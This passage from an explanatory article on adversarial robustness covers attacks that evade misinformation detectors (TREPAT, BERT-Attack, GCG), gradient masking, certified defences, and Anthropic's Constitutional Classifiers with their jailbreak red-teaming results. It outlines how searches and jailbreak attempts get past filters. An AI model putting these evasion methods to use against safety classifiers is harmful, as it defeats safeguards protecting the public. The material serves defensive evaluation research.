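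| COVID-19 claims | 74 | 68 | 99 | 100 |

RoBERTa resisted BERT-Attack much better than BERT did on propaganda and partisan news, although part of that gain may come from RoBERTa itself rather than the retraining. Almost all of the gain disappeared under stronger searches.

Human raters, however, judged that only 7% of the BeamAttack examples they read kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. All of these examples came from the fact-checking task, and 96% targeted RoBERTa. BLEURT had rated BeamAttack's examples for that task and classifier at 0.84 on average. BeamAttack picks its final version with the same BLEURT measure that later helps to score it, so it favours texts that BLEURT overrates. The 100% in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how many false claims a propagandist could get past RoBERTa. The raters read no examples from the other tasks, where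 a changed word is less likely to matter.

### Rewriting with a language model and 50 attempts

A social network would probably block an account long before it had submitted 900 versions of one article. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) cite estimates that platforms allow between 10 and 100 posts a day, and they give the attacker 50 queries per text. On a news article, standard BERT-Attack can use all 50 queries before it replaces any words, because it first masks each word in turn.

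Their method, TREPAT, generates possible changes with a language model that runs on the attacker's own computer, so this step uses no queries to the classifier. It splits the text into sentences or phrases and has the model reword each one. The team tried six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six instructions, such as to simplify the text or make it more formal. In one example, the model changed "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" to "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease".

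Such rewordings usually change more than the attacker needs, so TREPAT breaks them into separate edits. The rewording of the food-price sentence contains three: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". A method that replaces single words could not make the second edit, which turns three words into two. TREPAT tries the edits one at a time and then in combination, keeping the five versions that lower the classifier's score most. If it runs out of edits, it prompts the model to reword the best version so far.

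The team compared TREPAT with BERT-Attack, BeamAttack and a version of BERT-Attack that skips the masking step and picks words at random. They report that TREPAT did best when queries were limited, especially on long news articles. Two linguists also compared a sample of TREPAT's texts with those of the best rival method for meaning and naturalness.

TREPAT still needs the classifier's numerical score after each attempt, and platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation.

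### Whether larger classifiers are easier to fool

The next table gives the score of the best targeted attack on each BODEGA classifier, so a higher score means the classifier was easier to fool.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
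| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM did worst throughout, but BERT was more robust than both Gemma models on three of the four tasks. According to the paper's summary, attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure is the relative difference between 0.52 and 0.41 on fact checking, not a difference in the share of texts that got through. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that a smaller classifier may be the better choice where people are trying to evade it.

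The untargeted attacks support this conclusion less well. They fooled the larger Gemma model less easily than BERT on partisan news and propaganda, about as easily on rumours, and more easily only on fact checking.

Even on fact checking, the result depends on which search is used. The figures below are the percentages of refuted claims that each search got past the classifier.

| Search | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
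|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 64 | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 75 | 49 | 38 | 40 |
| BERT-Attack (words suggested by BERT) | 85 | 62 | 76 | 80 |

Misspellings had almost no effect on the Gemma classifiers, and synonyms affected them less than they affected BERT. The Gemma classifiers looked weaker mainly because BERT-Attack, the strongest search, did better against them. But BERT-Attack sometimes changes names and dates, and in this task the attacker may alter the evidence as well as the claim. Some edits may therefore make a refuted claim agree with its evidence, the kind of problem that Yoo and Qi suspected when RoBERTa looked more vulnerable than BERT. The BODEGA paper does not explain the size result, and people would have to relabel the altered claims to test this explanation.

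The classifiers differed in training method as well as size. The researchers adjusted all of BERT's parameters, but for Gemma they used a less resource-intensive method that trains a small set of added parameters at reduced numerical precision.

### Size within one family of models

Comparing models that differ only in size removes most of that problem. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) built classifiers from ten Pythia models, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from several newer Qwen2.5 models. The tasks included spotting spam, labelling film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two chatbot replies.

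The main search, GCG, appends ten tokens to the unchanged original text. With white-box access to the model, it uses the gradient to find promising changes to those tokens, keeps the best one, and repeats. The added tokens are usually gibberish, which would look strange in a news story but might not matter to a spammer. The researchers checked a sample by hand to make sure the labels were still correct.

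Larger classifiers were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of identifying the longer of two words.

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. Howe's team retrained the classifiers in rounds, adding 200 new adversarial examples each time. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more to process.

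Howe and colleagues then tested whether the training still worked when the added tokens were moved. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, the larger classifiers kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones lost more. When the tokens came at the beginning, no classifier was reliably protected, so a spammer who knew about the training could put them there.

The team also compared the computing power needed for attack and defence on the spam task. When a defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep a 2% success rate. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every model size tested. The advantage shrank as the classifiers grew, and Howe's team suggest that it could eventually pass to the defender if the trend continues beyond the largest model they trained.

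### Disguises that nobody tuned to the classifier

Several newer studies find a clearer benefit from size, but they apply the same changes to every model instead of searching for changes that fool each one. Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, studied classifiers that sort chatbot requests into mathematics, code or general text so that each can be sent to a suitable model. They asked GPT-4o to disguise 500 mathematics problems as programming requests at three levels. The easy level changed the vocabulary, the medium level changed the structure, and the hard level presented the problem as a different kind of document, such as a bug report.

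The table shows the percentage of disguised problems that each classifier still recognised as mathematics. The last two rows show small classifiers that the researchers trained on the internal values of two Qwen3 models.

| Classifier | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 93 | 64 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 98 | 64 |
| Trained on Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Trained on Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 12 | 0.4 | 0 |

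GPT-5 did much better than its smaller version, GPT-5-Nano. But the trained classifier did no better with the larger Qwen3 model, even though it had recognised 87% of the undisguised problems. How the developer gets a label from a model may therefore matter more than its size. Another method in the study compares the model's internal values for a request with the averages for each category. One version of this method did better on the larger Qwen3 model and another on the smaller one.

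The researchers used the GPT models only to check that the three levels increased in difficulty, and they report no human labels for the rewritten problems. Some readers might reasonably classify a problem about debugging a program as a coding request.

*FLUKE* (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems with small edits. Its unrobustness score for spelling changes (lower is better) fell from 10% with 8 billion parameters to 2% with 70 billion, and stayed at 2% with 405 billion. For negation, the score fell only from 22% to 17%, then rose to 18%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split words into unusual tokens at random. On a multilingual set of mathematics problems, this reduced performance by 21% in a model with 4 billion parameters and by 16% in one with 14 billion. Neither study tested a classifier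 against an attacker, but the spelling result matches Gemma's resistance to DeepWordBug.

### Why the threat model changes the answer

Suppose a small classifier mislabels 10% of the allowed versions of a text, a large one mislabels 1%, and each version an attacker tries is an independent draw. The attacker's chance of finding at least one error in $q$ attempts is $1 - (1-e)^q$, where $e$ is the classifier's error rate.

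| Attempts | Small classifier fails (%) | Large classifier fails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 99 | 39 |
| 500 | over 99.9 | 99 |

A study that applies one fixed edit would find the large classifier ten times as robust. A study that allows 500 queries would find almost no difference, as BODEGA might when its searches use hundreds of queries on a news article. Real searches don't draw versions at random, but with enough attempts they too can exploit rare errors. This could explain why larger models do well against fixed edits but show no consistent advantage against a search.

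It does not explain how a larger classifier could do worse. The altered labels and different training methods in BODEGA could explain that, and perhaps so could real weaknesses that larger models learn on some tasks, as the spam result from Howe's team suggests.

A platform choosing between BERT and a larger model can't tell from the number of parameters which will be harder to fool. It would have to attack both under its own query limits and have people check the altered texts that fool them. The advice to prefer a smaller classifier would have been wrong for partisan news, where the larger Gemma model was by far the hardest to fool. Przybyła's team also recommend using the classifier to decide which posts moderators read first, rather than to make the final decision, because a person can easily spot many of the altered texts.

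## False signs of robustness and mathematical guarantees

In the CheckThat! contest, a retrained classifier held up well against one search for adversarial examples but failed against stronger ones. A defence can also make a classifier look much more robust by disrupting the search, without changing any of the classifier's answers.

### How extreme confidence hides the signal

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect deliberately with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, which they had trained to label film-review sentences. The classifier computes one logit for each category, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, changes how confident the classifier appears:

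$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the logit for category $c$. A temperature below 1 pushes the highest probability towards 1 but doesn't change which category has the highest logit, so every text keeps its label.

TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find which deletion lowers the probability most. Suppose that the logit for "positive" is 4 higher than the logit for "negative" on a favourable review, and that deleting a word reduces this difference as follows.

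| Text | Lead | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 4.0 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Without "charming" | 3.0 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Without "film" | 3.9 | 0.980 | 1.000 |

At the ordinary temperature, TextFooler can rank "charming" as more important than "film". At the lower temperature, all three probabilities are within a trillionth of 1. Software that stores about seven digits rounds them to exactly 1, so neither word seems to have any effect. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the signal that guides a search for adversarial examples but does not remove the examples.

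Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the ordinary and overconfident versions of the classifier. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. With two categories, exact arithmetic would give the same order at any temperature, so rounding probably caused most of the difference. A very high temperature also makes differences between probabilities hard to detect, because it brings every probability close to 50%.

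### Restoring the signal

An attacker who can see the logits can undo the trick by choosing a new temperature. Raina's team chose the temperature that made the probabilities best fit a set of labelled texts, a procedure called temperature calibration. They searched for adversarial examples using the recalibrated copy, then gave the altered texts to the original classifier. Since the two versions always choose the same label, a text that fools the copy also fools the original.

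The paper reports accuracy under attack, which converts to these attack success rates, in per cent.

| Classifier | TextFooler | TextFooler after calibration | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 80 | 77 | 77 |
| Same classifier made overconfident | 39 | 80 | 26 | 76 |
| DDi-AT | 36 | 79 | 24 | 74 |
| Trained on DeepWordBug examples | 74 | 74 | 57 | 57 |

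DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image recognition, makes classifiers overconfident, though its inventors did not intend this. Raina's team traced the overconfidence to one step, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every update. Removing that step lowered the classifier's average confidence from 99.97% to 96.98%. Adding the step to ordinary training also produced an overconfident classifier. A developer who tested DDi-AT only with the standard searches would have concluded that it cut TextFooler's success rate by more than half.

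Testers can notice this problem before anyone runs an attack. DDi-AT's average confidence was nearly 100%, but it labelled only 88% of unaltered sentences correctly, which should have made a tester suspicious. The classifier trained on DeepWordBug's examples had ordinary confidence, and its smaller improvement remained after calibration.

For the underconfident version, fitting the temperature to labelled texts barely changed DeepWordBug's success rate, which rose from 64% to 65%. Raina and colleagues then chose the temperature at which the search did the most damage, which raised the success rate to 75%. This method requires repeating the attack at several temperatures, and an operator might notice so many similar queries.

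An outsider who sees only rounded probabilities can't recover the lost digits, but can still reuse examples found against another classifier or run a search that needs only labels. Examples that DeepWordBug found against the ordinary classifier fooled DDi-AT on 45% of the sentences DDi-AT had labelled correctly, compared with 24% when DeepWordBug attacked DDi-AT directly. A label-only search such as ROCKET would work equally well on the ordinary and overconfident versions, because both give the same labels.

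Raina's team also used temperature to achieve a real but limited gain in robustness. They set the temperature to 200 during training, which squeezes the probabilities together, so the classifier learns to compensate by spreading its logits further apart. After calibration, TextFooler's success rate fell from 79% to 69% and DeepWordBug's from 76% to 60%, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. The gain was much smaller on a collection of tweets labelled by emotion.

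### Adapting the search to the defence

A tester should therefore use knowledge of the defence to design the search, an approach researchers call adaptive testing. The tester needs to work out which signal the search relies on and whether the defence has removed it. If the defence is a spelling checker, the tester should try correctly spelled replacements. If the defence makes the classifier's scores uninformative, the tester should recalibrate them or use a search that doesn't need them.

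The strongest recent evidence of false robustness comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested 12 well-known defences for language models. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using both automated searches and human attackers, and broke all 12 fully or substantially. They argue that most defences in this area no longer face strong adaptive tests, even though researchers have studied the same kind of problem for a decade.

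Adaptive tests take more work, and a tester may not have the resources to run one for every defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attacks all but one defence with a search that takes the defence into account, and reports which one it could not test this way within the budget.

Even an adaptive search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy and on ρ, the measure for single-word changes. A lower bound requires a proof that no allowed change can alter the classifier's label, a guarantee called certified robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof.

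### A range that contains every version

Jia and colleagues certified their film-review classifiers with interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition. The method calculates a range that must contain the classifier's score for every allowed version of a text. If the whole range lies on the correct side of the threshold, no allowed version can change the label.

Suppose a linear classifier represents each word in the review "great film" with two numbers, $a$ and $b$. It computes $2a - b$ for each word, adds the results, and labels the review "positive" if the total is above 0. Each word has two allowed synonyms.

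| Word | a | b | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| superb | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| terrific | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| movie | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| picture | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The first step replaces the three choices at each position with a box, which records only the smallest and largest value of each number. For the first position, $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.4. For the second, $a$ lies between 0.0 and 0.2 and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.5.

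The second step finds the lowest and highest totals that the boxes allow. The weight on $a$ is positive and the weight on $b$ is negative, so the lowest total combines the smallest $a$ with the largest $b$:

$$\text{lowest} = 2(0.8 + 0.0) - (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.7$$
$$\text{highest} = 2(1.0 + 0.2) - (0.1 + 0.2) = 2.1$$

The range is 0.7 to 2.1, entirely above the threshold. We therefore know that all nine versions of the review are positive without having classified any of them.

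The range is wider than necessary. The lowest total that real words can produce is 1.2, from "superb picture". The bound of 0.7 comes from combining the $a$ of "terrific" with the $b$ of "superb", which gives a vector that belongs to no word. If the threshold were 1.0, all nine versions would still be positive, but the method could not prove it. So a failed certificate is not evidence that an adversarial example exists.

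A neural network repeats the second step for each layer, using the ranges from one layer as inputs to the next. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which turns a range of −0.3 to 0.5 into 0 to 0.5. When a network multiplies two uncertain numbers, as an LSTM does, the method multiplies their endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. The ranges tend to widen at each step. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they grow exponentially with the number of layers and were too wide to give any usable result for BERT.

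### Certified accuracy on film reviews

An ordinary classifier gets almost no certificates, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to make the ranges narrow. Their training objective was

$$(1-\lambda)\,L + \lambda\,L_{\max}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the original text, $L_{\max}$ is the highest loss that the calculated range allows, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training began with small boxes and gradually enlarged them to full size. The network also learned to rearrange its word vectors so that a box fitted each group of synonyms more closely. Without this rearrangement, the convolutional network never reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy.

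The table shows the results for that network on 1,000 film reviews. True robust accuracy lies between the two percentages in each row.

| Training | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy after a genetic search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| With four randomly altered copies of each review | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| Certified training | 74.2 | 75.0 |

For the certified network, the two figures are less than one point apart, so a better search could not lower the result much. For the network trained on random copies, robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took more than three hours. However, certified training took two to four times as long as ordinary training.

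The certified network had lower clean accuracy, 81% instead of 89%. By the calculation that Gilmer and colleagues used, it makes fewer errors overall only if attackers send more than about 11% of the reviews. Jia's team found that the network reached only 86% accuracy on its own training data, and that making it larger did not help.

The list of allowed words may have contributed to this drawback. In Jia and colleagues' examples, the search replaces "worst" with "toughest" and "bad" with "wicked". A network that must give the same answer for all these words has to ignore some differences in meaning.

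### Certificates for character edits

Interval bounds work for replacements because the text keeps the same number of units. If an attacker inserts a letter, everything after it shifts by one position, and the intervals no longer line up. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) dealt with this in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* by limiting how much any single edit (inserting, deleting or replacing one character) can change the score.

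Suppose the correct category leads another category by $m$, and one edit can change that lead by at most $G$. The classifier's answer is then safe against any number of edits up to

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{m}{G} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the division is exact, the last edit could produce a tie.) With $m = 2.6$ and $G = 1$, any two edits leave a lead of at least 0.6. The researchers calculate $G$ by multiplying together a limit for each layer, and during training they scale the layers so that $G$ never exceeds 1. Their method, LipsLev, then needs to run the classifier only once per text.

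On news topics, the researchers' most accurate classifier labelled 74.8% of unaltered texts correctly. LipsLev certified 38.8% of the texts against one edit and 13.9% against two. The researchers also checked every possible single edit and found that 62.1% of the texts would be labelled correctly whichever edit was made, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the texts that were safe against one edit. This check took about 29 seconds per text, compared with a hundredth of a second for LipsLev.

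These classifiers are small convolutional networks that read one character at a time, and 74.8% is low for this task. The ordinary DeBERTa classifier that Raina's team trained on the same news collection reached about 94%. LipsLev can't certify such a model, partly because one changed character may alter several of its tokens. Transformers, which include BERT and DeBERTa, also have no fixed limit on how much their output can change.

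### Voting over random versions

In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many randomly altered versions of a text, and the most common label becomes the final answer. The certificate comes from a bound on how much an attacker's changes can shift the vote. The method doesn't require calculating bounds through the network, so it can be applied to much larger models.

*SAFER* makes the random versions by replacing words with entries from their synonym lists. Let $g(y)$ be the share of random versions that get the correct label $y$, and let $q$ be the most that this share can change under any allowed set of replacements. The answer is certified if

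$$g(y) - q \ge g(c) + q$$

for every other label $c$. Suppose the attacker may change one word, and the lists for the original word and its replacement are the same length and share 80% of their entries. The attacker's text then produces the same random versions as the original at least 80% of the time, so $q$ is 0.2. With two labels, the correct one needs at least 70% of the vote. If the attacker may change two such words, the overlap falls to $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and the required share rises to 86%.

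In practice, the operator estimates the vote from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty, and each text takes many runs of the classifier. Random replacements can also remove information that the classifier needs. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's clean accuracy had to drop from 96% to 82% for it to gain some robustness. That paper was promoting a rival method, which certified 76.45% of film reviews against word replacement.

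SAFER requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker will use. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that RanMASK, a method Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this requirement. It hides randomly chosen words instead of replacing them. If an attacker changes two words in a 100-word text and each random version shows only five words, about 90% of the versions contain neither changed word. The attacker can therefore shift the vote by at most about 10 percentage points, whatever the new words are. But the classifier has to label each version using only five words.

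Later methods cover more kinds of change. *Text-CRS* (2023) uses different kinds of random noise for replacing, reordering, inserting and deleting words, including one that works for all four. It reports better certified accuracy against word replacement than earlier methods. *AdaptDel* (2025) creates its random versions only by deleting tokens, at a rate that can vary, yet certifies against a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements. Deletion is enough because a random version that drops an inserted token could also have come from the original text. The limit applies to token edits, not character edits.

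### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes specified in advance. Huang and colleagues, who developed interval bounds for text at the same time as Jia's team, describe the aim as verification against a "predefined class" of attacks. Paraphrases and new spelling tricks fall outside that class, so the proof does not guarantee that the classifier will withstand them.

A misspelling can put a review outside the certificate for Jia's film-review classifier. The classifier deletes every word outside its 50,000-word vocabulary before classifying a review, so a misspelled "terrible" will probably disappear from its input. The certificate covers replacing "terrible" with an approved synonym, but not removing the word. Similarly, a two-edit certificate doesn't cover putting spaces between the letters of "idiot", which takes four insertions. Normalizing characters before classification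 can bring some disguised texts back within the certified set, but not a threat that someone has reworded.

The guarantee is also specific to each text. A certified accuracy of 74.2% leaves about a quarter of the reviews without a useful guarantee, and an attacker who can choose the starting text can look for one of those. A certificate also doesn't show that the classifier labeled the original text correctly. If the classifier approves a harmful message, a proof that synonyms won't change its answer means that it will also approve the versions with synonyms.

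A platform should therefore compare the changes a certificate covers with the evasions in its own records before it gives up any clean accuracy. If abusive users mostly add spaces and look-alike letters, a synonym certificate could be mathematically correct and still stop almost none of their evasions.

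## Classifiers that screen what language models read and write

Companies that offer chatbots use text classifiers to block requests and replies that could help someone cause serious harm. A certificate of robustness to synonym substitutions is little use here, because users can write any prompt. Developers have instead paid people to try to get past the classifiers, and measured how long they took and how much information they got.

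### Where the classifiers sit

An input classifier reads the user's request and can block an openly harmful one before the language model answers, but it has to predict the reply from the request alone. An output classifier reads the model's reply, as the bank's filter for financial advice does. An exchange classifier reads both together, so it can assess the reply in the context of the request.

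Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier has to catch harmful text before the reply is finished. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a classifier they built at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It scores the unfinished reply after every token and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold. In a test on 10,000 replies to attacks, the system stopped 117 only after harmful information had appeared.

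Developers also train the language model to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker has to get past both that training and the classifiers. The attacker has only indirect control over the reply, because the model writes it.

### Why a rare miss matters

Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A miss could contribute to many deaths, whereas a spam message that gets past a filter wastes a few seconds of the reader's time.

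A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to reveal information its safeguards are meant to block. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, each of which gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. They argue that a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps, so one leaked answer would rarely be enough.

They illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A detailed answer gives the user a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. Without classifiers every answer is detailed, and the chance of finishing is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. With classifiers, they assume that 60% of answers are detailed and 40% half-detailed, based on their most successful tester. The average chance per step is then

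$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

and $0.77^{50}$ is about 2 in a million. This is a reduction of roughly 36,000 times. Sharma and colleagues, who sampled the outcomes at random, report a median reduction of about 100,000 times.

They present the model as an illustration, since real steps depend on each other and people can recover from mistakes. The result also depends heavily on the number of steps. With only three steps, the same assumptions lower the chance of success from 86% to 46%, so a few leaked answers could matter a great deal. The blogger Simon Willison made a related objection to the test described below, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

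### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment on filters that must almost never fail. The researchers, mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model added one sentence to a passage of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject the sentence if it introduced an injury to a character.

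The classifier was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters. After ordinary training, it went through three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the classifier's score. People labelled the resulting examples, which avoided the problem of replacements that change the correct label without anyone noticing.

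The team then measured how many minutes contractors needed, on average, to find one failure.

| Contractors | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| With the tool | 13 | 26 |

Retraining roughly doubled the time needed to fool the classifier, but a contractor with the tool still needed less than half an hour. The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier without knowing which one each passage had fooled, and generally found the injuries less blatant in passages that fooled the retrained versions.

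The classifier looked much more reliable on ordinary test data. Among 100,033 randomly generated passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of them both before and after adversarial training. A tester using random passages would have to label about 50,000 to find one failure.

The low miss rate came largely from a very strict threshold. The final filter rejected any sentence it rated more than 0.18% likely to involve injury, which included about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little damage in story writing because the language model could write another sentence, whereas a chatbot can't replace a user's blocked question. When people compared filtered and unfiltered continuations, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

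The researchers later concluded that they had fallen well short of their aim and that their first announcement was too positive. After the paper appeared, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage with an explicit violent death. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%. They suspected that it had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. They did not think the project showed that adversarial training can't work, because they had retrained the classifier too rarely and used mostly examples with borderline injuries.

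### Training data from written rules

Redwood needed people to label every example, whereas Sharma and colleagues generated most of their training data with language models. They started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the prohibited kinds include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted kinds include explaining school chemistry.

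A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies for each category. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise be mislabeled. The team then translates and paraphrases the examples, adds versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a language model generate more attacks. It trains the classifiers on all of these examples and on harmless text.

If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for people to collect them. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of prohibited content, because a classifier whose only chemistry examples were about weapons and labelled harmful might treat any mention of chemicals as a warning sign, much as Perspective did with the names of minority groups.

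### What 183 testers found

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding faults. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all ten prohibited questions. This kind of testing, called red teaming, is adaptive because testers change their approach after each failure.

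A language model graded each reply against answers from a model without safeguards. A reply counted as a success if it earned at least half the points of a typical answer from that model. Getting past the filter is useless if the reply no longer contains the information, so grading serves the same purpose here as checking that an altered review keeps its true label.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded answer, none succeeded on more than five. The researchers estimate that testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but acknowledge that this figure may be inflated because testers reported their own hours.

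The red teaming also exposed faults outside the classifier. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so the model's replies were less useful than the scores indicated. One report appeared to describe a universal attack until the team found a software error that had kept sending text after the classifier flagged it.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so the red teaming showed only that a filter too strict to deploy was hard to bypass.

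### A deployable version and a public test

The team then built a more practical system to screen for chemical weapons content, with a longer permitted list and smaller classifiers. They tested it automatically on synthetic jailbreak attempts, many of which used kinds of alteration held out of the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the research, reports that 86% of 10,000 attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

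The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four people passed all eight, all of them in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal. The company pointed out that the test made the attackers' work easier, because the classifiers did not change during the week and an automatic grader told the attackers when they had succeeded. A real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked.

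The results of the automated and public tests are compatible, because the 4.4% success rate is an average over prepared attempts, while the public testers could keep looking for an attempt that worked. As with misinformation detectors, a low failure rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can try many times.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing at Anthropic found weaknesses in classifiers that read the request and the reply separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with exchange classifiers, which read the two together but use 50% more compute. To reduce compute, they screened every exchange with a lightweight classifier and sent only suspicious ones to a more powerful one.

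Suppose a first classifier uses a third of a unit of compute per exchange and passes 10% of exchanges to a second classifier, which uses 1 unit for each exchange it checks. The average compute per exchange is $1/3 + 0.1 \times 1$, or about 0.43 units. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the second makes the final decision. But the second classifier never checks harmful exchanges that the first one misses.

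The final system further reduces the computation needed for the first check by using a linear probe. The probe takes the internal numbers a language model produces at each token as it writes, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. For one mid-sized open model, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combined their scores. The combination did better than either alone, partly because the two tended to make different mistakes.

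Other developers also start with a check that uses little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that identifies the topic, such as biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses similar arrangements for Google's model and traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images.

The next table compares the four systems in the 2026 paper. A method counts as a serious failure if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

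| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious failures | Test queries | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The extra computation required has clearly fallen by a large amount, to about 1% for the final system on one of Anthropic's models, according to the company. The improvement in robustness is less certain because there were so few failures. If the final system failed as often per query as the previous one, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The team also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests,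 and the systems guarded different Claude models.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the previous system's reward programme hadn't found one either, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A more capable attacker might therefore find a universal jailbreak even when paid volunteers don't.

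Some successful attacks also made the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that a future attack might reduce accuracy less.

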